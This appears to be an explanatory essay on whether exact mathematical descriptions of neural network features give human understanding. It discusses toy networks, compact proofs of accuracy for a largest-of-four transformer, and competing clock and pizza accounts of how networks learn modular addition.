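# Whether a mathematically exact description of a neural network feature amounts to human understanding

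## What an exact description is and what understanding it would require

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which properties of its input a trained neural network represents and how it turns them, step by step, into an output. Much of what researchers find has an ordinary name. For example, a language model may contain an internal signal for legal language or for Hebrew text. Other signals match no existing word, and researchers can describe them precisely only with a formula, a geometric shape or an algebraic structure. Such a description can be exactly right, but whether the people who have it understand the signal is a separate question.

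The field assumes that networks have a description people can understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the work so far largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. In one sense, an exact mathematical description is already available without further work, even though exactness sounds like what the field is missing.

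An exact description of a network is a formula or procedure that gives its output for every possible input. Every trained network already has one in its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and the rules for multiplying and adding them. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, wrote that "we understand the math of the trained network exactly", but that it did not understand why this arithmetic leads to the behaviour people see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, still begins from the statement that "we do not understand how they work". It points out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) observes that a network's full computation is as complete a program of its behaviour as anyone could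 hope for, yet researchers do not count knowing it as understanding.

Philosophers have discussed this gap in other contexts. Strevens (2024) holds that a person can have a correct explanation of something without understanding it, because understanding also requires grasping the explanation. On his account, grasping a property is roughly being able to recognise instances of it.

### A network small enough to read

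A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. At the end the network produces logits, one score for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

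Take a network that receives two whole numbers from 0 to 9, *a* and *b*, and chooses between the answers "same" and "different". It has one layer of two neurons, then two logits:

- neuron 1 = ReLU(2*a* − 2*b*)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(3*b* − 3*a*)
- logit for "different" = 3 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2
- logit for "same" = 3, whatever the input

For the inputs 7 and 4, neuron 1 gives 6 and neuron 2 gives 0, because its total is −9. The logit for "different" is 18, which is greater than 3. With the inputs swapped, neuron 1 gives 0, neuron 2 gives 9, and the logit is again 18.

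These four lines are an exact description, but a reader can go through them several times without seeing what they compute. The unequal weights cancel, so whichever neuron is active, the logit for "different" is six times the gap between the two numbers. The network therefore answers "different" whenever *a* and *b* differ by more than a half, which for whole numbers means whenever they differ at all. This summary adds no facts to the four lines, but it makes clear what the arithmetic does.

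The gap between *a* and *b* is a feature of this network, a property of the input that the network represents internally. The network represents it as a weighted combination of the two neurons' activations. Researchers call such a combination a direction because they picture each neuron's activation as a position along its own axis. Large networks spread features over many more neurons. Anthropic described a single neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). When its researchers looked for combinations of neurons instead, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which a person could label immediately. A feature can also be a curve through the space of activations, which no single direction captures.

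Some features are hard to label even in the toy case. Neuron 1 represents twice the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*, or zero if *a* is not larger. English has no word for that, though the formula states it completely. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are right, and nothing in the process favours intermediate quantities that people have needed to talk about. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that words survive if people can use them in many settings, so nobody has coined one for the exact placement of the chairs around a particular table. They also expect machines to have concepts that people have never formed. Their example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and they think the general idea behind it is still not understood.

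A description can also predict every output correctly and still be wrong about how the network computes it. Suppose someone claims that the small network squares the difference between *a* and *b* and checks whether the result is zero. This predicts the correct answer for all one hundred pairs of whole numbers, but the network doesn't square anything. The claim lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a description matches what the network actually computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, warn that published explanations of networks can be plausible but incomplete, or correspond to nothing inside the model. Checking outputs alone will often miss these mistakes.

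### Four tests of understanding

People are poor judges of whether they understand something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) reports the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that we often think we know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are wrong. It is safer to judge understanding by what a person can do. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, bases his whole account on this. He points out that a teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will list the problems the student can solve. Four abilities are useful for judging descriptions of networks, and each comes from earlier work on understanding.

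Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that human cognition is limited enough to leave only a few orders of magnitude in dispute. Linear models with thousands of inputs and very deep decision trees fail this standard, even though people often call such models transparent, and a compact neural network may do better than either. Lipton also noted that a large model may need little work for a single prediction. A decision tree may have a great many branches, for example, but each input follows only one path through them. The definition is still in use, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it by capping the depth of its decision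 trees.

*Predicting behaviour without full calculation.* The philosopher Henk de Regt, initially with Dennis Dieks, tied understanding to the intelligibility of theories. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations". Someone who knows that the small network responds to the gap between its inputs can see at once that adding 2 to both numbers changes nothing, and that moving them further apart raises the logit for "different". De Regt offers this only as a sufficient condition, so a theory might be intelligible without meeting it. He also makes it depend on the scientists' skills, so the same formula can meet the condition for some readers and not others. The reviewer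 worries that a just-so story might be intelligible, consistent and in line with the observations, yet give no understanding worth having.

One proposed requirement for understanding is a description shorter than the computation it describes. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* proposes that to understand a thing is to have a small, accurate representation of it and the ability to generate the information one needs from that representation. It borrows its measure of size from minimum description length, which adds the length of a general rule to the length of the data the rule doesn't account for. For example, a long string of alternating zeros and ones compresses to "it alternates, starting with 0", with no data left over. A person must also be able to use the compression. An encoding of the symbols in a proof may suit a computer without helping a student. Brevity has strong support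 in interpretability, where some researchers hold that no understanding is meaningful without compactness and others measure understanding by the length of proofs.

Understanding a network includes noticing when a description of it is wrong. Avigad counts the ability to recognise legitimate inferences and reject illegitimate ones as part of understanding Euclid's geometry. In a closely related example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanics who understand engines can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others, even in an engine they have never seen. The philosopher Stephen Grimm holds that grasping a structure consists in this ability. It helps catch errors because it yields predictions that can fail. Suppose someone claims that neuron 2 in the small network has no effect on the output. If so, setting its weight in the logit to zero should change nothing. A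 person who understands the network will instead expect the inputs 4 and 7 to now produce "same" while 7 and 4 still produce "different", and one run is enough to settle the disagreement. This ability matters most to an auditor, who must judge whether someone else's claim about a network is true.

The encyclopedia also reports that Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa do not think such abilities set understanding apart, because ordinary knowledge already involves similar ones. They may be right, but the tests require only that people who understand a network can do these things and that people who do not understand it will eventually fail.

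The tests can give different results for the same network. One person might know only the four lines of arithmetic above, and another only the sentence "it answers 'different' unless the two numbers are equal". The first can work out any output by hand but may have to calculate afresh for each pair. The second can predict the answer for every pair of whole numbers from a description much shorter than the computation. If the inputs are 4.2 and 4.0, the first person calculates a logit of 1.2 for "different", which is below 3, and correctly reports "same". The second confidently predicts "different" and has no way of seeing that the sentence is false for these inputs.

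Mathematicians have long complained that a person can verify each step of a proof in turn without really understanding it. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, quote Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, to this effect. Wilkenfeld knew a student who memorised an entire proof for a logic exam so that he could write faster. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost.

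### Two answers

One view is that a formula for a nameless feature helps its readers because formal language extends what they can name. The ellipse was once only a sort of flattened circle. Geometers gave it a name and defined it as the set of points whose distances from two fixed points add up to the same total. People who know only school mathematics can now recognise ellipses, draw them with two pins and a loop of string, and use them to talk about the orbits of planets. Avigad gives a grander example, Riemann's definition of the complex zeta function, which opened a line of reasoning that led Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin to their proofs of the prime number theorem in 1896. Some evidence suggests that people can also acquire concepts from machines. Hewitt and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four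 top grandmasters.

The other answer is that the formula only moves the gap in understanding from the feature to the mathematics. Grandmasters, after all, were about as well prepared for those lessons as anyone could be. One of Avigad's own examples can be used to support this answer. The numbers 5 and 13 are each a sum of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product, 65 = 8² + 1². The same holds for any two such numbers. School algebra proves this by multiplying out and regrouping, but leaves the result mysterious. A second proof takes one line, provided the reader already knows that *a*² + *b*² is the norm of the complex number *a* + *bi*, and that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Avigad values the second proof for the ideas it brings in, and he is surely right about readers who have those ideas, but other readers need more preparation to follow the shorter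 proof.

This preparation is the reader's prior knowledge, the concepts they must already have for a description to be short for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi account for this dependence on prior knowledge by defining conciseness as the length of an explanation relative to a background theory. Wilkenfeld is less concerned about it because, under minimum description length, the choice of language makes little difference if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. But the data are not rich for a small network with a one-line formula, and learning the language may take more effort than the formula saves.

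Whether an exact description helps people understand a feature therefore depends largely on how often the same mathematics recurs. The definition of an ellipse is worth learning because ellipses appear in so many places. A formula that fits one feature of one network would be more like a word for those chairs around the table. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that new words help only with concepts just beyond what the learner can currently grasp. They doubt that the components researchers find inside networks meet this condition, because researchers identify them without considering what people are able to learn.

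The two answers lead to different expectations about people who have been given a formula and taught the mathematics behind it. If formal language extends what they can name, they should be able to predict what the network will do and recognize false claims about it, much as someone who knows ellipses can spot a badly drawn one. If it only moves the gap in their understanding, they should be able to do the calculation but little else.

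## A network that finds the largest of four numbers, and proof length as a measure of understanding

Judging whether a description is shorter than the computation it describes requires measuring both. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed doing this with mathematical proofs. Anyone can establish how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. People who understand how the network works should need much less computation to prove that it is accurate, and the size of the reduction would indicate how much they understand.

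The researchers tried this on a very simple task. A network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and four numbers was the longest input length at which it was still feasible to run every case. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the trained networks give the right answer for 99.92% of all inputs.

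### How the network finds the largest number

The networks are transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, but these have only one layer, with one attention head and no MLP layer (the part of a transformer that applies a function such as ReLU to weighted sums). The attention head combines information from different positions in the input. It computes a score for each position, raises the constant *e* to the power of that score, and divides by the total, so that the positions' shares of attention add up to 1. Each position also has a list of values, one for each possible answer, and the head averages these lists, weighted by the shares. The last number in the input also affects the logits through a path that bypasses the head.

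Larger numbers receive exponentially more attention, and the head copies what it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues based this account on one network, then took the same measurements in all 151.

Multiplying the weights that determine attention gives a 64 × 64 table of scores, one for each pairing of a number with a possible last number. The researchers applied singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes a table as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. The largest pattern was about 620 times the size of the next. In this pattern, the last number makes almost no difference, and the score rises by an average of 1.236 with each step up in number. Since *e* to the power of 1.236 is about 3.44, each number receives about 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it. For the input 12, 50, 49, 3, this gives 50 about 77% of the attention, 49 about 23%,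 and the other two almost none. If 46 replaces 49, 46 receives less than 1%.

A second table of the same size holds the values that the head copies. In almost every row, the entry for that row's own number is the largest, and the others are about 22 lower on average. The exceptions are the rows for 0 to about 6, which matter only when all four input numbers are that small, in roughly 0.01% of cases. The order of the numbers affects attention so little that removing its effect from the scores left the average accuracy practically unchanged. The direct path also contributes very little.

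Someone with this account can pass two of the tests of understanding fairly easily. The first is working out the output by hand, which means looking up four attention scores, turning them into shares, averaging four rows of 64 values by those shares and adding the row for the direct path. The few hundred multiplications are tedious but probably fit within Lipton's "reasonable time". The second is predicting the network's behavior without calculating. Rearranging the first three numbers should change nothing, and mistakes should be most likely when the two largest numbers are close together. Measurements of the network the researchers examined most closely support the second prediction. Copying the largest number usually gives the correct answer a lead of at least 7. The second-largest number can typically add up to about 13 to a wrong answer's logit if it is one below the largest, but only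 about 0.3 if it is four below.

### From the account to a proof

Each proof shows that the network's accuracy is at least some number *b*. It consists of a program that calculates *b* from the network's weights and a mathematical argument, written on paper, that the program's result can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program carries out. They call a proof compact if it needs few operations, and they call a bound tight if *b* is close to the true accuracy.

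The account of how the network works determines which inputs the program can treat together and which parts of the network it can avoid calculating in full. Interpretability researchers often test an account by ablation, replacing the supposedly unimportant parts with zeros or averages and checking whether the network still works. Here the program instead uses the most harmful values those parts could have, which the paper calls pessimal ablation. For the direct path, it can find the largest boost the path could give any wrong answer and subtract this from the correct answer's lead. If the correct answer still leads, the program counts the network's answer as correct without calculating the direct path's actual contribution for that input.

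The empty proof, at one extreme, shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. This is true by definition, so the proof requires no calculation and gives no information about the network. The brute-force check, at the other extreme, runs the network on all 16,777,216 inputs. It takes about a minute and gives the exact accuracy. The argument that its result is valid takes one line, because the result is the accuracy by definition. The check would work equally well on a network that nobody had ever examined. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that, for a single input, a record of the network's calculation is a formal proof of its output but typically a poor explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also denies that enumerating all of a network's inputs amounts to an insightful explanation of it.

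Between these extremes, running the network on only some of the inputs gives a better bound without requiring any understanding. Gross treats this as the baseline in an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Checking half the inputs proves an accuracy of up to 50% for half the work, and understanding should allow a proof to do better than that.

The proof that the paper calls cubic does far better. It is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of how many different numbers can appear in the input. The proof relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average, and an average cannot be more extreme than the things it averages. For the input 12, 31, 50, 20, the program checks simpler inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 12, 12, 50, 20 and 31, 31, 50, 20. If the network gets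 all the simpler inputs right, it must get the original right too. The researchers had to prove a careful version of this argument that stays close to the attention patterns the network can actually produce. The most obvious version proves nothing, because the worst possible average gives no attention to the largest number. The order of the numbers matters so little that the program can assume the worst order.

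The cubic proof gives an average bound of 0.9531 with about 2²⁵ operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ for the brute-force check. By the paper's count, 2²⁵ operations would be enough to run the network on about four inputs. The method also works on networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, where it proves an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. A brute-force check of such a network would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3.

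Sub-cubic proofs use more of the account to avoid going through every combination of three numbers. Because attention falls off so quickly, the program can treat all numbers at least a certain distance (usually between 1 and 5) below the largest as a single case, using the most harmful copying values among them. It counts inputs with a second-largest number closer than this as wrong, even though the network gets nearly all of them right. The standard sub-cubic proof has an average bound of 0.702 and takes about 2²¹ operations.

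Low-rank proofs go further by skipping the full calculation of the attention table, the direct-path table, or both. They calculate the dominant patterns exactly and bound how much the rest could matter. The versions the paper calls quadratic also find that bound without multiplying matrices together.

### What a proof leaves unexplained

The number of operations measures how much work a proof takes, but Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much of the network the proof explains. They used unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof is right about the network's structure. A brute-force check assumes nothing about that structure and treats the network as a lookup table with 64 logits for each of the 16,777,216 inputs, which makes 2³⁰ values, or about a billion. The cubic proof needs only the tables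 for attention, copying and the direct path, plus two small ones for the effects of position. Together they have 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴. The dominant pattern in the attention table can be written as just two lists of 64 numbers, so proofs that use it can leave even less unexplained.

The following figures from Gross and colleagues are averages for the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two.

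| Proof | Lower bound on accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 (exact) | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

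The fall from a billion dimensions to a few thousand looks less impressive next to the network itself, which has only 8,320 weights. The sub-cubic proof leaves about as many values to fill in as there are weights, and the best proofs leave about half as many. So none of these proofs gives a much shorter description of the network than its seven weight matrices do. But the proofs do shorten the work of establishing how the network behaves on all its inputs, which is the kind of brevity the researchers set out to measure.

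### Why small errors compound

The bounds get much worse towards the bottom of the table, although the account of the network is the same throughout. Most of the loss comes from small errors that the account does not explain.

The attention table is a product of four matrices. To avoid multiplying them, a proof can separate the main patterns in each matrix and treat the remainders as errors. In the network the researchers examined most closely, the remainders together change the difference between any two scores in a row by less than 1.85. Moving up by one number adds about 7 to the score, so the actual error is small by comparison.

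However, the program cannot determine how the remainders combine without multiplying the matrices, so it has to allow for the worst case. Suppose two 32 × 32 matrices contain random positive and negative entries of similar size. Each entry in their product is a sum of 32 terms, most of which cancel out, so the total is typically about six times the size of a single term. In the worst case, nothing cancels and the total is 32 times the size of a single term. Over three successive multiplications, the gap between the typical and worst cases grows to a factor of about 180.

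Gross and colleagues tried several ways of bounding the error. Their best method showed that it was at most 5.67, about three times its true size, which still allows a useful bound on accuracy. A version of that method that needs less computation, proportional to the number of weights, gave 97. The crudest calculation gave 2,732, about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, and a proof that allows for an error that large cannot show that larger numbers receive more attention.

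The researchers describe these remainders as structureless noise, but one of their own checks suggests that this description misses some minor structure. When they replaced the entries with random values from the same distribution, the maximum difference was about 1.31. The actual figure is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. They suspect that training allows larger errors among larger numbers, because a large maximum usually has a wider gap below it.

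It isn't obvious that anyone needs to understand this noise. In his slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross asked, "Do we even want an explanation of it?" But larger networks will probably make the problem harder to ignore. He told Filan that some noise comes from parts of a network that do important work elsewhere, so researchers can't just remove it. He was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise that does nothing, and he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. The 2024 paper also suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

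### Whether a shorter proof means more understanding

Gross told Filan that finding a reasonably short proof is "understanding-complete", meaning roughly that nobody can do it without understanding the network. In his slides, he also draws the converse conclusion, that failing to shorten a proof reveals a lack of understanding.

The largest-of-four networks provide some evidence for this. Across the 102 proof strategies Gross and colleagues compared, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They could not significantly shorten the part of the proof that deals with the copying table, and they do not know how the network's weights copy 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions. They also learned some facts about the networks from the proofs. For instance, replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row barely affected the bound, so the direct path must depend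 very little on the last number.

Some proofs treat the attention table as a single pattern plus an error. This description is more faithful to some of the 151 networks than to others, and the bounds were tighter for the networks it fits better, even among proofs of the same length. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. For networks with longer inputs, the figure ranged from 22% to 42%.

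Across all the strategies combined, though, more understanding goes with worse bounds. The researchers identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. They argue that a proof with more understanding compresses the network more, and that compression usually loses information. This is reasonable, but it means that neither a proof's length nor its bound is enough by itself to rank two accounts.

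The correlation between proof length and understanding, which the paper calls only "suggestive", is also weaker than it first appears, because it comes largely from the enormous difference between brute force and every other proof. Among the sub-cubic proofs, length has little relationship to understanding. The low-rank attention proof uses more of the account than the standard sub-cubic proof and leaves fewer dimensions unexplained, but it takes slightly more operations. The work it requires grows more slowly as networks get larger, but this network is too small for that advantage to show.

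A more basic difficulty is that the number of operations a computer performs is a poor measure of the effort a reader has to make. No person could follow the two million operations of the sub-cubic proof, but the plain-words account takes a few seconds to read. The researchers note that the dominant attention pattern hardly depends on the last number and rises almost in a straight line. They add that their proofs do not require these facts, so an automated search for compact proofs could not be expected to find them. Yet these facts allow a person to say that each number receives about 3.44 times as much attention as the one below, which is the most useful statement about the network and one that a proof can omit while being as short as the method demands.

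The method makes this more likely because it measures a proof's length by the time needed to check it and ignores the time needed to find it. The sub-cubic proof is a small example. The simplest way to find its distances takes longer than the brute-force check, but the proof only has to store and verify them. By 2025 Gross was working on proofs based on crosscoders, which are small networks trained to re-express the activations of all of a larger network's layers as combinations of a few features. He told Filan that a crosscoder's output comes close to a proof almost automatically. Such a proof would include a re-encoded copy of the entire dataset. It might be quick to check even if nobody had learned how the network works, and short proofs would then no longer be connected to human understanding. The 2024 paper gives some reason to expect this. It concedes that its proofs led to no "qualitatively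 novel insights", and the researchers had understood the networks before they wrote the proofs.

Later work has taken up the method without settling how to measure length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity, and they argue that a useful bound generally requires a mechanistic explanation. Jaburi contributed to one of the proofs in the original paper, so their support is not entirely independent. Gross and various co-authors have extended the approach to networks that perform modular addition or multiply permutations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses a different standard, defining a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour per input, averaged over the training data. This is closer to Lipton's observation that a large model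 may need little work for any single prediction. A proof about accuracy, by contrast, has to cover all the inputs at once. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the field still had no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description in April 2026, which helps explain why it has no agreed way to measure the length of one.

Loose bounds are also hard to interpret, because they may mean that the account is wrong or only that the proof is clumsy. The sub-cubic proofs, for example, have to bound sums of two quantities that both depend on the same number. Taking the worst case of each quantity separately can assign that number two different values at once, which is impossible. One device reduces this error by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the worst cases. It raises the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 for the same networks, with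 the same number of operations and unexplained dimensions after rounding. Most of the improvement comes from better algebra, though some comes from understanding, since knowing which quantities vary little helps in deciding where to use the device.

An auditor therefore can't tell from a low bound alone whether the account behind the proof is wrong. The auditor can rely on the bound, because the argument behind it holds for any weights and a mistaken account cannot push it above the true accuracy. If someone claimed that the network attends mainly to the smallest number, a proof based on that claim would probably give a bound near zero. But a proof based on the correct account can also give a bound near zero. When the researchers used only singular values to limit the error in the direct path, their proof covered about 57 of the 16,777,216 inputs. To find out which account is wrong, the auditor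 would do better to give the network 12, 50, 46, 3 and see how much attention the 50 receives.

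## Modular addition and the formulas successively proposed for it

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. On a clock with *p* hours, numbered from 0 to *p* − 1, the sum of two numbers is their ordinary total, minus *p* if the total reaches *p*. If *p* is 59, for example, the sum of 20 and 45 is 65 − 59 = 6.

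Small networks can learn modular addition perfectly, and checking every answer takes almost no time, since addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 pairs of inputs. The only dispute is therefore over how the networks compute their answers. Researchers have published at least five accounts since 2023, and most correct an earlier one.

### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It had four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and got the others wrong. It began to answer new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

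According to their account, the network places each number on a circle. It represents *a* by two coordinates, cos(2π*ka*/*p*) and sin(2π*ka*/*p*). The frequency *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 go round the circle. At frequency 1 the circle is a normal clock face, and at frequency 12 each number is 12 places further round than the one before. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry are enough to combine them:

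- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). For the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1.

Suppose *p* = 59, *a* = 20, *b* = 45 and *k* = 12. The correct answer, 6, scores 1, but the wrong answers 1 and 11 both score 0.994. Each is 5 away from 6, and at frequency 12 a shift of 5 covers 60 places on a circle of 59, ending one place from where it started. With a margin this small, a slight error anywhere in the network could change the answer.

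Adding up scores from several frequencies solves this. At frequency 18, the answer 1 scores −0.987. If frequencies 21 and 22 also contribute, with equal weight, the correct answer, 6, scores 4 in total, 1 scores about 0.85, and no wrong answer scores more than about 1.9. A network discussed below uses these four frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies, and four others with the same design used three or four each. The frequencies differed from network to network.

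The evidence for this formula was strong. With five fitted coefficients, one per frequency, it accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values lowered the network's error on new pairs. The network's performance fell to chance when the five frequencies were removed from the logits, and improved when everything else was removed.

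The formula also helped explain grokking. By tracking how much the network's performance depended on the five frequencies, the researchers found that the new method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, before accuracy on new pairs jumped. They could therefore detect the change before it showed in accuracy, though they conceded that they could not predict when the jump would happen. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the method to other kinds of group composition in *A Toy Model of Universality* and called the algorithm "completely understandable".

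Both identities require multiplying a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*, and this step was only partly explained. An attention head can do it, because it multiplies the values it copies by attention shares, and here both depend on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that did this, one for frequency 35 and one for frequency 52. The other two heads only made the inputs larger. For the remaining three frequencies, the multiplication apparently had to happen in the MLP layer, where ReLU offers no obvious way to multiply. The researchers showed that the right products could be read from the layer's output, but not how the layer produced them.

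### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if attention can't multiply. They compared ordinary transformers trained on addition modulo 59 with transformers whose attention was constant, giving both numbers equal weight. The constant-attention transformers learned to add just as well.

Such a network can only add the coordinates of *a* and *b*, which amounts to finding the midpoint between two points on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. If each possible answer has its own line, the lines cut the circle into slices, and the network has to determine which slice contains the midpoint.

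The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, or half plus a half turn if the midpoint falls on the far side of the centre. Doubling the angle gives the sum in both cases, because twice a half turn is a full turn. ReLU can do this approximately without multiplying anything. Two ReLU neurons with opposite inputs add up to an absolute value, and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2*t*. The resulting score for an answer *c* is

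|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which gives the pizza method a weakness the clock lacks. If two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum. At frequency 12 the first factor is 0.965 for 20 and 45 but only 0.027 for 20 and 52, so the method has to rely on other frequencies to add the second pair.

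Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two methods apart. In the constant-attention network they examined most closely, the logit for the correct answer depended clearly on the gap between the two numbers, but in the ordinary transformer it did not. When they removed everything except a single circle from the constant-attention network's number representations, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

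A third comparison measured how the logits change when the representation of either number changes slightly. The pizza method adds the two representations, so a small change to either one should have the same effect. The clock method multiplies them, so the effects should generally differ. On a measure where 1 means identical effects, the constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.

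A person who knew only the clock formula would have no reason to expect any of this. The constant-attention networks gave the same answers as the ordinary ones and represented numbers by the same circles. People already knew the clock formula, so it was a natural guess for both.

As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks moved from pizza to clock, and some seemed to use the clock at certain frequencies and the pizza at others. Wider networks kept using the pizza at higher attention strengths, and after several tries the researchers found a pizza in a very wide transformer with ordinary attention. More seriously, by their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers used circles to represent numbers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future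 study. Together, the two formulas therefore describe a minority of the networks they trained, even though all those networks solved the task.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

In the pizza account, the MLP layer doubles an angle. It was less clear how a trained layer does this, because trained layers do not use the two-term approximation above. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues print the weights of the 44 neurons that handle one frequency in a related network. The first receives 0.530*x* − 1.135*y* + 0.253, where *x* and *y* are the summed coordinates, and the others are similar. The weighted total of all 44, when plotted, is very close to 8 cos(2*t* + 2), where *t* is the midpoint's angle. The plot confirms that the layer doubles the angle, but it is hard to see why from the list of weights.

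*Modular addition without black-boxes*, by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, objects that earlier work treated the MLP layer as a black box and described it by listing its output for every input. For addition modulo 59, a full table of logits has 205,379 entries, while the MLP layer in their networks has about 131,000 weights. Yip and colleagues call such a description a "null interpretation", since it is entirely accurate but larger than the layer it describes. It also fails the test of predicting behaviour without full calculation, because compiling the table requires the full calculation.

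Their own explanation, for networks with constant attention, starts from a pattern in the weights. Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Write *w* for 2π*k*/59. Apart from a factor that depends only on *a* − *b* and is the same for all neurons at that frequency, a neuron's activation is

ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)],

where *φ* is the neuron's phase, the amount by which its wave is shifted. The neuron's influence on the logit for *c* is also a wave, cos(*wc* + *ψ*), with a phase *ψ* of its own. When the researchers plotted the two phases against each other, *ψ* was almost exactly twice *φ*. A straight line through the points for frequency 12 explained more than 99% of the variation.

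This doubling is what makes the layer work. Multiply the two waves together and plot the result as *φ* runs from −π to π. Each neuron's contribution to the logit is the height of this curve at the neuron's own phase, multiplied by a number that reflects how large the neuron's weights are. If that number is the width of a rectangle, the contribution is the rectangle's area. Adding up all the neurons is then the same as estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, as students do when they first learn integration. The exact area is

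∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

with the integral taken from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock's score, multiplied by a constant.

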